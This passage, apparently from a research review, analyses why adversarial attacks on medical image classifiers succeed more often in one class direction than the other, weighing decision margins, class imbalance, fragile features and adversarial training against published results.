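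One-pixel attacks depend on a different margin. In a linear classifier, the best single pixel to attack is the one with the largest product of weight and room for change, and the sum of all the weights hardly matters. A black pixel can become much brighter but no darker, so attacks in one direction may be easier even if both classes lie equally far from the boundary. Wang and colleagues found that pixels in the foreground of a photograph were far more vulnerable than those in the background. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, found that a network's resistance can vary greatly between attacks on a few pixels and attacks on all of them. The one-pixel results of Tsai and colleagues are therefore only an indirect test of the per-pixel margin.

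### Class sizes and loss weights

Training reduces the total loss over all images, so a class with more images has more influence on where the boundary goes. If the scores of both classes have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means are a distance $D$ apart, the threshold with the fewest errors lies away from the midpoint, towards the smaller class, by

$$t=\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\,\ln\frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

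where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of images in the larger and smaller class. With means four standard deviations apart, a ratio of 2.7 to 1 moves the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation, and a ratio of 100 to 1 moves it by 1.15. The closer the classes are to each other, the more their sizes matter.

Weighting the errors of one class more heavily works like adding images of that class. Weighting classes in inverse proportion to their size makes the two sides of the ratio equal, so the threshold returns to the midpoint. With more than two classes, a large class can push its boundaries with all neighbouring classes outward, making it harder for an attack to move images out of that class and easier to move others into it. The nevus, the largest class in Tsai and colleagues' skin images and the hardest for their attack to change, fits this description.

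*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) gives a more formal version for two classes. In its model, the constant term $b$ of the decision boundary reflects class imbalance, and the sign of $b$ determines which class has the higher error rate, both with and without an attack. If that held generally, ordinary errors would be enough to predict which class is more vulnerable to attack.

But it can't hold for classes with different spreads. In the worked example with a threshold of 0, the classifier misclassifies 2% of A and 16% of B before any attack. After a shift of 3, it misclassifies 84% of A and 69% of B, so A now has the higher error rate.

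### Do ordinary errors predict the easier direction?

If a badly placed threshold causes the gaps, attacks should mostly push images towards the class that the classifier already favours. Recall, the share of a class's images that the classifier recognises before the attack, gives a rough test. None of the studies below makes this comparison, but their published figures allow it:

| Images | Recall before the attack | Easier direction | Towards the class with higher recall? | Towards the larger class in the data? |
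|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | Normal 65%, pneumonia 100% | Normal to pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| Mammograms | Cancer 59.5%, negative 87.6% | Cancer to negative | Yes | Yes |
| Retinal scans | Normal 100%, diseases 79–97% | Normal to disease | No | No |
| COVID-19 collection | Normal 95%, COVID-19 91% | Normal to COVID-19 | No | Yes |
| Brain scans | Glioma 94%, meningioma 98.5% | Meningioma to glioma | No | Yes, but loss weights offset the difference |

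Recall predicts the easier direction in two of the five cases, no better than guessing. Class size predicts it in four, but one of those is the brain-scan study, where Pagonis and colleagues weighted the errors to cancel the difference in size. Results from outside the table are also evidence against class size as a predictor. Hirano and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 points between normal and CNV in a retinal network trained on classes of equal size, and their COVID-19 networks were easiest to push towards the class that was by far the smallest.

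The mammogram classifier of Zhou and colleagues is biased towards "negative", as measured by the share of each class it misclassifies. Raw label counts would misleadingly suggest a bias towards "cancer", because the classifier labelled 89 images "cancer" when only 74 showed cancer.

For the mammograms, the threshold could account for much of the gap. If the scores of both classes had the same spread and both kinds of edit shifted them by 1.9 standard deviations, the recall figures alone would give success rates of about 92% for cancer to negative and 74% for the reverse. The measured rates were 95.5% and 65.5%. This is only a plausibility check, because two separate networks made the edits and their effects may not have been equal.

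The pneumonia X-rays fit this pattern too, but unequal class sizes probably don't explain the threshold's whole shift. If the scores of the two classes have equal spread, recalls of 65% and 100% put the threshold at least 1.1 standard deviations from the midpoint between the class means. Having 2.7 pneumonia X-rays for each normal one would explain a shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations. Either something else in the training or the images must have moved the threshold further, or the scores of the two classes must differ in spread.

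In the COVID-19 collection, the recalls are too close together to predict much. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the recalls imply 29 errors and the precisions (the share of each label that is correct) imply only about 21.

The retinal scans are the clearest case that a misplaced threshold can't explain by itself. The classifier recognised nearly every normal scan and missed 21% of those with drusen. Yet the one-pixel attack changed the classification of normal scans far more often than it made the classifier label drusen scans as normal.

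### Perfect recall with a small margin

Distance could still explain the retinal result, because a classifier can recognise every image of a class even when the boundary is very close to them. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this can happen, using the example of a classifier that separates birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs the beak.

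In ordinary training, a network learns highly variable features quickly and less variable ones slowly. In a small experiment with overlapping classes, Haldar and colleagues' network classified all training and test data correctly after 100 passes, but the decision boundary was still close to the data and moved away only with much longer training. Wang and colleagues mention a related theory that images stay near the boundary because they contribute little to the loss once the network classifies them correctly.

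Tsai and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes, so their networks may have had small margins. However, the theory treats both classes alike and doesn't predict which will end up closer to the boundary.

The brain scans show how high recall and high vulnerability can go together. Suppose that the scores of both tumours follow normal distributions and that each budget shifts all scores by the same amount. The recalls put the average glioma 1.5 of its own standard deviations from the threshold and the average meningioma 2.2. The three shifts can then be set to match the flip rates for meningioma, which leaves only the ratio of the two spreads to choose. If glioma scores are 2.6 times as spread out, the model gives these rates:

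| Budget | Glioma to meningioma, model | Glioma to meningioma, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 0.03 | 34% | 33.9% |
| 0.05 | 53% | 53.7% |

In this model, gliomas lie on average 1.8 times as far from the threshold as meningiomas. Because gliomas are so scattered, more of them fall on the wrong side without any attack, but most of the rest are hard to flip. The model also accounts for the small gap at the lowest budget without assuming that FGSM works badly on gliomas.

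The fit is close, but it rests on three budgets, and the flip rates cover only confident, correct predictions while the recalls cover all patients. The same numbers would result if both tumours had equally spread scores and the attack shifted meningioma scores 2.6 times as far. The flip rates therefore can't show whether the tumours differ in their distance from the decision boundary or in their sensitivity to the attack.

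### Class separation in pathology models

A comparison of two network designs on tissue slides looked at both distance and sensitivity. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, to distinguish three types of kidney cancer. Both did equally well on slides from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.96. On 450 small image tiles, PGD was much more successful against the ResNet:

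| Budget | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14% | 2% |
| 0.00075 | 35% | 7% |
| 0.0015 | 50% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 61% |

To find out why, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues examined the list of numbers that each network computes just before its answer (2,048 numbers for the ResNet and 768 for the transformer). They reduced each list to two numbers, then measured how far tiles lay from the centre of their class and how far the class centres lay from one another. In the transformer, tiles of the same class lay closer together, the class centres lay farther apart, and the gradients were smaller. In terms of the margin formula, the correct class's score had a larger lead over the others, and that lead shrank more slowly as the perturbation grew.

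Size and pretraining alone don't seem to explain the transformer's resistance. It had more parameters than the ResNet and was pretrained on more images, so the researchers also tested BiT, a convolutional network with more parameters and pretraining than the ResNet. PGD still succeeded on 46% of BiT's tiles at a budget of 0.0015.

These measurements support the margin account of why one network is more robust than another, but they don't explain why attacks between two classes succeed more often in one direction than the other. The distance between two class centres is the same in both directions, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues report success rates for all classes together. They also trained on equal numbers of tiles per class, which removes one likely cause of a gap between directions. The spread of each class around its own centre, along with success rates for each pair, would be more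 informative.

### What a direct test would measure

An attack succeeds when an image's smallest adversarial perturbation is within the budget, so finding that easily flipped images have small margins is very weak evidence for the margin account if the margins were measured by running the attack. A real test must predict success from quantities measured before the attack, such as each correctly classified image's lead in score and gradient size. Recording these two quantities separately would show whether meningiomas start closer to the threshold or respond more strongly to small changes. If the margin account is right, the ratio of score lead to gradient size should also predict the direction gap at untested budgets.

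Checking those predictions requires an attack that finds close to the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. On a network for small photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the average distance to the boundary at 2.3% of an image's total length with DeepFool and 12% with FGSM. Part of that difference arises because FGSM doesn't try to minimise total length. Still, an attack that overestimates margins more for one class than for the other would distort the gap between them. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either, so it is better to use several attacks.

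The shortest distance also does not measure how many directions lead across the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) samples random directions within a space of adversarial directions and measures how far an input can move along each before the classifier's answer changes. Both the distances and their variance grew with the number of dimensions in the space. Two classes with the same shortest distance could differ in how much of the space around them is vulnerable, which would matter most for a limited random search such as the one-pixel attack.

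The threshold explanation is easier to test. Researchers could move the threshold until the classifier has the same error rate on both classes before the attack, then measure the gap again. For a two-class classifier, the direction of the FGSM step doesn't depend on the threshold, so researchers can calculate the success rates at any threshold from the scores of images already attacked. If Pagonis and colleagues kept those scores, they could run this test on their brain scans without any new attacks.

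## The features the classifier relies on

An image's score lead and gradient size describe how easily it crosses the decision boundary, but they don't explain why a classifier responds so strongly to changes that a radiologist can't see. One explanation is that the classifier relies on patterns that predict the diagnosis well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. If it relies on such patterns more for one class than for another, attacks should move images out of that class more easily.

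### Robust and nonrobust features

This explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if its sign tends to agree with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

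A robust feature stays useful even after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A nonrobust feature correlates with the correct class on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter the images to make that correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Two features can be equally useful for classification and still differ greatly in robustness. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each pixel varies independently within a class, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In one feature, 10,000 pixels are on average 0.02 brighter in class B than in class A. In the other, 25 pixels are on average 0.4 brighter. Averaged over its pixels, each feature separates the classes by 10 standard deviations. But an attacker can move the faint feature halfway from one class average to the other by changing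 each pixel by 0.01, or less than 3 of 255 brightness levels. Doing the same to the strong feature requires changing each pixel by 0.2, or 51 levels. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour the strong feature over the faint one.

### Training on mislabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used an attack to alter each photograph so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

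In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five medical image collections. They trained a network on the original images. For each training image that it classified correctly, they chose a target class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. They labelled each attacked image with its target class, trained a second network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on clean images with their true labels. The second network reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall over all classes) of 59% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%.

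The attack hardly changes the visible anatomy, so an X-ray relabelled "normal" still shows pneumonia, and only the perturbation connects the image with its new label. A second network trained on these relabelled images can therefore do well on clean images only if the patterns the attack introduced also occur in real images of the target class. So these attacks don't just exploit random quirks of the first network.

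The perturbation may also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and cite an estimate that its effect is small. They also ran a version in which every class had one fixed wrong label, so a network relying on visible features would answer wrongly, and the trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The pneumonia experiment has the same safeguard if the randomly chosen target was never the true class. With only two classes, every X-ray would then carry the opposite label, and a network that learned the visible signs of pneumonia would score below 50% on clean images.

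The medical images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and both networks were the same type of convolutional network. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 raised the second network's accuracy slightly on some collections and lowered it by more on others, but its accuracy stayed well above chance.

None of this shows a difference between directions, because Mouton and colleagues chose targets at random and published one accuracy per collection. For pneumonia, a balanced accuracy of 82% means that the second network recognised at least 63% of each class, but the two recalls could be equal or nearly 40 points apart. The first networks' results can't show a gap either, because a strong attack at 4/255 left almost no correct predictions in any class.

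### How fragile features could produce a gap

With two classes, A and B, a nonrobust feature helps the attacker equally in both directions. Raising it moves an image from A towards B, and lowering it by the same amount moves an image from B towards A. Attack success rates differ between the two directions only if one class also has stable evidence that the other lacks.

Suppose that a classifier adds up a stable and a fragile score and answers B when the total is above zero. An attack can shift the fragile score by 2 but the stable one by only 0.2:

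| Image | Stable score | Fragile score | Total before attack | Total after attack | Answer after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1.2 | B |
| Class B | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1.8 | B |

The classifier recognises A only by a fragile pattern, so a small perturbation can move an image out of A. The attack can also add that pattern to an image of B, changing its fragile score from +1 to −1, but B's stable evidence outweighs the change.

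In this example the attack shifts both totals by 2.2, so the gap is still a difference in score lead. The features explain where that lead comes from. This explanation can yield its own predictions only if someone measures how fragile each class's features are without measuring margins, which the relabelling experiment could do. If a network trained only on nonrobust features recognises class A well, and a network trained to ignore them often misses it, attacks should move images out of A easily. Mouton and colleagues trained both kinds of network, so the recall for each class would be enough to make the prediction.

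The argument also depends on some features being much more fragile than others. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this on CIFAR-10. The first layer of their network had 16 channels, each of which detects one kind of local pattern. They fed the network a clean photograph but replaced the output of a few channels with the output for an attacked version of it. Replacing three particular channels lowered accuracy by 98%, while most other sets of three had little effect. The same channels were the most fragile under different types of attack. Coppola and Lee averaged their results over all classes. Repeating the test for each class would show whether the classes whose images are easiest to get misclassified depend most on the fragile channels.

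A rival account attributes the fragility to how a network stores features, not to the features themselves. In Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues' *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. If a network stores more features than this space has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so changing one feature also changes others. The same feature can therefore be robust in one network and fragile in another. In a small artificial task, networks with as many dimensions as classes resisted all 1,000 attempted attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much overlap in nonrobust networks as in robust ones.

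Overlap may explain why some pairs of classes are more vulnerable than others, but it doesn't explain a gap between directions. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear network, the best perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta_{j\to k}\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where $W_e$ turns the input into the internal representation, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the two classes. Swapping the classes only reverses the sign, so, as in any linear classifier, a gap must come from unequal leads before the attack.

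Medical classifiers also need less overlap between classes. The ResNet50 in the kidney cancer study, for example, computed 2,048 numbers to separate three classes. But a network may use far fewer dimensions than it has. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights in a network for ten classes, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the overlaps and the structure of successful attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

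### Adding a finding or removing one

A scan counts as diseased if any part of it shows a sign of disease, and healthy otherwise. An attacker may therefore be able to cause a false alarm by creating a sign anywhere, but would have to suppress every sign to hide a disease. This suggests that healthy images should be easier to change.

It is equally plausible that hiding a sign of disease is easier than faking one, because a convincing fake needs a particular structure, while hiding a real sign may only require disrupting it. The difference between presence and absence is therefore a reason to expect a gap in attack success, but it doesn't settle which direction is easier.

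Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) encountered this difference in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* when they tried to explain classifiers' answers. Their usual method looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the answer when everything else is masked. For the answer "tumour", those pixels show what the classifier relied on. The method is much less informative for "no tumour", because there is no tumour to locate. For images classified as negative, they instead looked for a small change that would make the answer positive. They took pixel values from the evidence in a similar diseased image and moved the pixels in a small rectangle towards those values, enlarging the rectangle if necessary. These edits changed predictions on brain scans and skin images, and were smaller than those generative networks needed. This supports the idea that false evidence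 in one place can be enough to make an answer positive, but they did not test changes from positive to negative.

Several results suggest that adding signs of disease is easier than hiding them. The one-pixel attack changed the classifier's label far more often for healthy chest X-rays and retinal scans than for diseased ones, and a single pixel seems better suited to imitating a small spot than to hiding a lesion that covers many pixels. The universal perturbations of Hirano and colleagues also pushed the labels of retinal scans towards CNV more easily than towards normal.

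However, editing mammograms removed cancer more often than it inserted it. Even in the chest X-rays, where "normal" most clearly means the absence of any of 14 possible findings, the one-pixel attack removed nodules, effusions and atelectasis more often than it added any of them alone.

That experiment did not test adding and removing findings equally. Tsai and colleagues coded each finding as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the search reduced the overall similarity between these codes and the classifier's scores. For a normal X-ray, it could do this only by raising scores. For an X-ray with one finding, it could lower that finding's score or raise any of the other 13, so much of the search may have gone into adding findings instead of removing the original one.

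The nearly symmetric chest X-ray results of Hirano and colleagues don't fit either version. Their ResNet50 had no gap, while the ResNet50 in the two-class experiment of Tsai and colleagues had a large one, even though "normal" meant the same in both. One possible reason is that a two-class network can learn signs of pneumonia and label images without them "normal", or learn signs of clear lungs and label images without them "pneumonia". Both solutions can be equally accurate, but changing "normal" to "pneumonia" means adding the learned signs in the first case and removing them in the second. The reverse is true for changing "pneumonia" to "normal".

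The idea applies poorly to skin lesions, because a harmless nevus is a visible finding. It also does not apply directly to glioma and meningioma, which are both tumours. That pair still has one of the largest gaps, so a large gap does not require one class to be healthy and the other diseased.

### Where the evidence for each tumour lies

A network might still default to one of two tumours when evidence for the other is missing. Masking parts of a scan is a rough way to test this, and Pagonis and colleagues did so to check their maps of what drives each diagnosis. They made one map from each of the network's first three groups of layers. For a fourth, they passed the outputs of the deepest group and the earlier groups through an added network that reconstructs the scan.

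The table gives three measures for each map. A hit means that the map's highest point lay inside the tumour, which would happen by chance about 1.8% of the time. The extra loss is the fall in the classifier's confidence after masking the top 10% of the map, minus the fall after masking a random 10%. The last measure is the average confidence as masking proceeds from none of the scan to all of it, highest points first. Each cell gives glioma, then meningioma:

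| Map | Hits | Extra loss of confidence | Average confidence during masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 31% / 11% | 0.44 / −0.01 | 0.37 / 0.85 |
| Second group | 6% / 7% | 0.55 / −0.01 | 0.37 / 0.92 |
| Third group | 21% / 4% | 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.80 |
| Combined | 91% / 67% | 0.14 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.85 |

The researchers concluded that most layers localise glioma, while meningioma depends mainly on the combined pathway. The loss of confidence supports this, since masking the areas highlighted by the first three maps lowered confidence for meningiomas no more than masking random areas did. The hits support it less well, because the second map's highest point was almost never inside a tumour of either type.

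These results are consistent with the higher flip rate for meningioma. If several layers carry evidence for glioma, an attack may have to overcome more of it. But the maps locate evidence without measuring how easily a small perturbation can reverse it. The combined map is also derived from the reconstruction of the scan, not directly from either tumour's score. Most of its precision came from the first group of layers. Removing that group's contribution reduced hits over both tumours from 80% to 9%, while removing the deepest group's contribution reduced them only to 72%. The map is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises meningiomas in its deepest layers.

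The last column suggests another explanation. As more of the scan was masked, confidence in glioma fell quickly, while confidence in meningioma stayed high on average. The network may therefore tend to label a scan "meningioma" when it has little evidence. Turning a meningioma into a glioma would then mean adding evidence, and the higher flip rate in that direction would match the one-pixel results on healthy images. However, heavily masked scans look unlike anything in the training data. Also, when Pagonis and colleagues started from a fully masked scan and restored voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in the order of the third map, confidence in meningioma averaged only 0.47. A simple check would be to see how the classifier labels a fully masked scan.

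The scans contain a plausible fragile feature and a plausible stable one. Healthy tissue differs in brightness between the two collections, and the difference reached 1.14 standard deviations in the test scans. It is spread across the brain and could work like the faint feature in the earlier example. Tumour volume alone separated the classes with an AUC of 0.81, and a small perturbation can't change the actual volume. The study doesn't establish how much the classifier uses either feature.

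### Attention that leaves the lesion

In an early study, *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) compared attention maps before and after attacks on two-class networks for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) and melanoma. On clean medical images, the network's attention was on the lesion. After the attack, it moved to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. In everyday photographs, attention stayed on the object after an attack, moving for example from a cat's ear to its face.

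PGD with a budget of only 1/255 reduced accuracy from between 88% and 94% to less than 0.5% on all three tasks, and on chest X-rays a budget of 0.3/255 reduced it to 0.6%. Ma and colleagues suggested two reasons for this vulnerability. Medical images are rich in texture that can interfere with classification, and networks built for everyday photographs are larger than these tasks require. They contrasted their budgets with the 8/255 or more that attacks on photographs often needed. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the figure for photographs came from targeted attacks and their own attacks were untargeted.

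The shift in attention fits the idea that attacks work through patterns other than the visible disease. It is weak evidence about which direction of attack is easier, since a healthy scan has no lesion for attention to shift away from, and Ma and colleagues did not publish success rates by class. The changed diagnosis may also have caused the shift, rather than the reverse, because a map for a different diagnosis would probably highlight different areas.

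Ma and colleagues also found that a simple detector could distinguish attacked images from clean ones using the network's internal activations, with an AUC above 0.98. This suggests that an attacked image's activations do not closely resemble those of an ordinary image of the class the network assigns it. Some attacks may therefore not use the target class's features at all.

### Attacks that use no predictive feature

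Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some attacks might work without changing any pattern that really predicts the class. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights. An attack that changes a predictive pattern should also change the copies' answers. If those answers hardly change, the attack probably exploits a blind spot of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

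They scored each successful attack from 0, for no change in the copies' answers, to about 1, for a change as large as the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks with very low scores depended strongly on the budget:

| Budget | Images that resisted the attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
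|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23% | 64% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14% | 40% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made attacks that deliberately left the copies' answers unchanged. Slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the attacked images restored the original answer for 86% of them, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks. When they repeated the relabelling experiment, training on ordinary attacked images gave 62% accuracy on clean photographs, but training on the network-specific ones gave 11%, almost the same as guessing.

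In the photographs, adversarial bugs were most common at small budgets. This is a serious problem for the feature explanation, because researchers can measure a gap between class pairs only at budgets where some attacks fail, and on medical images those budgets are often small. The relabelling results of Mouton and colleagues come from attacks at 4/255, so they don't show that attacks below 1/255 use the same features. How common adversarial bugs are in medical images remains unknown, and the large share of bugs at 1/255 applies only to the minority of photographs on which the attack succeeded.

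If a gap in attack success between class pairs comes from weaknesses specific to one trained network, it should shrink, disappear or reverse when researchers retrain the network from different starting weights. Pagonis and colleagues trained four versions of their brain-scan classifier on overlapping sets of patients but attacked only the best one. Attacking the other three would show whether meningioma scans are still easier to flip to another class, and testing each version's attacked scans on the others would show whether the attacks exploit features the versions share.

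In the retinal results of Hirano and colleagues, the untargeted attack pattern built for one network seldom worked on the others, so the networks probably shared few of the features it exploited. Yet all seven networks were easier to push towards CNV than towards normal, which would be unlikely if their weaknesses were unrelated. This shared direction could arise if every network gave CNV scans a larger score lead than normal ones, even if each relied on different fragile patterns.

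## What happens to the gaps when training changes

If researchers think they know what causes a gap, they can train the classifier again without that cause and see whether the gap shrinks. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, is the best-studied change of this kind. It solves a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

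For each training image $x_i$, the inner maximization, usually about ten steps of PGD, searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked images, and the two steps alternate. A classifier gains little from a nonrobust feature because the inner attack reverses it. Adversarial training should therefore narrow a gap caused by such features, but it may well leave one caused by how the images of each class are distributed.

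### Equal classes with unequal robustness

The early results come from everyday photographs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that classes differ in accuracy and robustness even when each has the same number of training images, and that adversarial training widens the differences. On CIFAR-10, "cat" was much more vulnerable than other classes. Networks of different designs had nearly the same strong and weak classes, with a similarity above 0.93 between their patterns of class accuracy, where 1 means identical. Changing the optimization method made almost no difference. Benz and colleagues therefore look for the cause in the images. Their comparison between designs mostly concerns clean accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the one-pixel experiments, in which the classes with large direction gaps changed from network to network.

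Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, also found gaps between classes on six image collections. After adversarial training, the most and least robust classes differed by about 6 points on handwritten digits, 40 to 50 on several collections of photographs and street numbers, and up to 80 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On CIFAR-10, "cat" was the least robust class and "automobile" the most robust in all 20 combinations of four versions of adversarial training and five attacks.

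Tian and colleagues' error tables are roughly symmetric, with models mistaking cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats, so these differences are not direction gaps. Cats are fragile because several other animals resemble them, while few classes resemble automobiles. With only two classes, however, every error goes to the other class, so a difference in robustness is also a direction gap. The photograph results are therefore more relevant to a pneumonia classifier than to one that distinguishes seven skin lesions.

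How much adversarial training really widens the differences is less clear than the papers suggest. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, give these error rates for CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255:

| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, standard training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
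| Attacked images, standard training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Under attack, the difference between cat and car grew from 0 to 48 points, but the attack had defeated the standard network completely, so any earlier difference could not show up at that budget. Clean errors avoid this problem, and their difference grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points. The ratio hardly changed, because the errors of both classes roughly tripled. Xu and colleagues ask whether the larger disparity merely follows from lower overall accuracy, and they turn to a theorem for the answer.

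A weak test attack can also hide part of the gap between classes. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by rescaling the network's confidence in each class. Against one adversarially trained network, the modified attack lowered the share of cats still recognised from 35.4% to 26.3% and of deer from 37.7% to 27.5%, but of automobiles only from 78.0% to 77.1%.

### The theorem for classes of unequal variance

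The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns within-class variation, or how much the images of one class differ from each other. It assumes two equally common classes whose images follow normal distributions:

$$x\mid \text{narrow}\sim\mathcal N(-\mu,\;\sigma^2 I),\qquad x\mid \text{wide}\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\;K^2\sigma^2 I),\qquad K>1$$

Here $\mu=(\eta,\dots,\eta)$ has the same value $\eta$ for each pixel, pixels vary independently, and images of the wide class vary $K$ times as much. The classifier is linear, and the per-pixel perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\eta$.

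Under these assumptions, the linear classifier with the fewest errors on clean images makes more errors on the wide class than on the narrow one. The classifier with the fewest errors on attacked images misclassifies even more clean images from the wide class, but fewer from the narrow class. Adversarial training therefore shifts errors on clean images from the narrow class to the wide one, rather than increasing errors on both.

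Both classifiers weight the pixels equally and differ only in their threshold. The best threshold on clean images gives the wide class extra room, which grows with the distance between the class centres. An attack moves each centre by $\epsilon$ per pixel towards the other, so the adversarially trained classifier sets its threshold as if the centres were closer together. This moves the boundary towards the wide class, leaving it less extra room.

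The theorem covers errors on clean images, but its formulas also give attack success rates. Suppose the wide class varies twice as much as the narrow one. Measure distance along the line between the centres in standard deviations of the narrow class, with the centres 6 units apart and an attack that moves every image by 1 unit:

| | Narrow class | Wide class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean errors, standard training | 1.3% | 3.0% |
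| Clean errors, adversarial training | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Attack success, standard training | 9.9% | 5.5% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 4.5% | 7.7% |

With standard training, the wide class has more ordinary errors but resists the attack better. Adversarial training reverses the gap, from 4 points in one direction to 3 in the other.

Gliomas also had more errors on unaltered images but were more resistant to attack, and a model in which glioma scores are more widely spread fitted the flip rates. If that model is right, adversarial training should move the boundary towards the gliomas and narrow the gap, or even reverse it. The same should happen if the attack instead shifts meningioma scores further, because training would have to leave more room for the class that moves more. Retraining the brain-scan classifier therefore could not show which explanation is right, but a gap that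 stayed at 50 points would be evidence against both.

In *TRIX*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) observe that cats, birds and deer, which they describe as having high within-class variation, lose robustness quickly as the attack budget grows, while automobiles and trucks lose it slowly. This result on real images fits the theorem, but it also fits the simpler explanation that animals resemble each other, which Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) prefer in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*. Distinguishing the two explanations would require varying the spread of one class while keeping its distance from the others fixed.

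### Giving weak classes more weight or more room

Most attempts to even out robustness adjust training class by class. Xu and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measure its error on each class. One version of their method gives more weight in training to classes with high error. Another raises the attack budget for those classes during training, which pushes the boundary further from their images.

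The second version works better against attacks. When Xu and colleagues raised only the loss weight on deer images that an attack could misclassify, fewer deer lay close to the boundary, but more were misclassified without any attack. Using a larger perturbation budget in training reduced errors under attack without increasing errors on clean images. This supports the margin account, since moving the boundary away from a class helped it, while weighting its errors more heavily did little.

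Combining both versions lowered the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%. By these figures, the other nine classes' average error under attack also fell, from 53.5% to 50.8%, but their average error on unattacked images rose from 13.5% to 15.9%.

Researchers disagree about whether weak classes need more perturbation in training or less. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, argue for less. They stop each attack at the decision boundary and train on the last image the network classifies correctly and the first it misclassifies, so classes that are easy to attack receive smaller changes. They also penalise the network when its scores for these boundary images favour particular classes. They found that the classes attacked images tend to be mistaken for are also the less robust ones, which again suggests that neighbouring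 classes are confused in both directions.

Zhi and colleagues choose the weights by a formula. If $R_k$ is the average loss on attacked images of class $k$, their method, CODAT, gives each of $K$ classes the weight

$$p_k=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}}\,\big(R_k-\bar R\big)\right)$$

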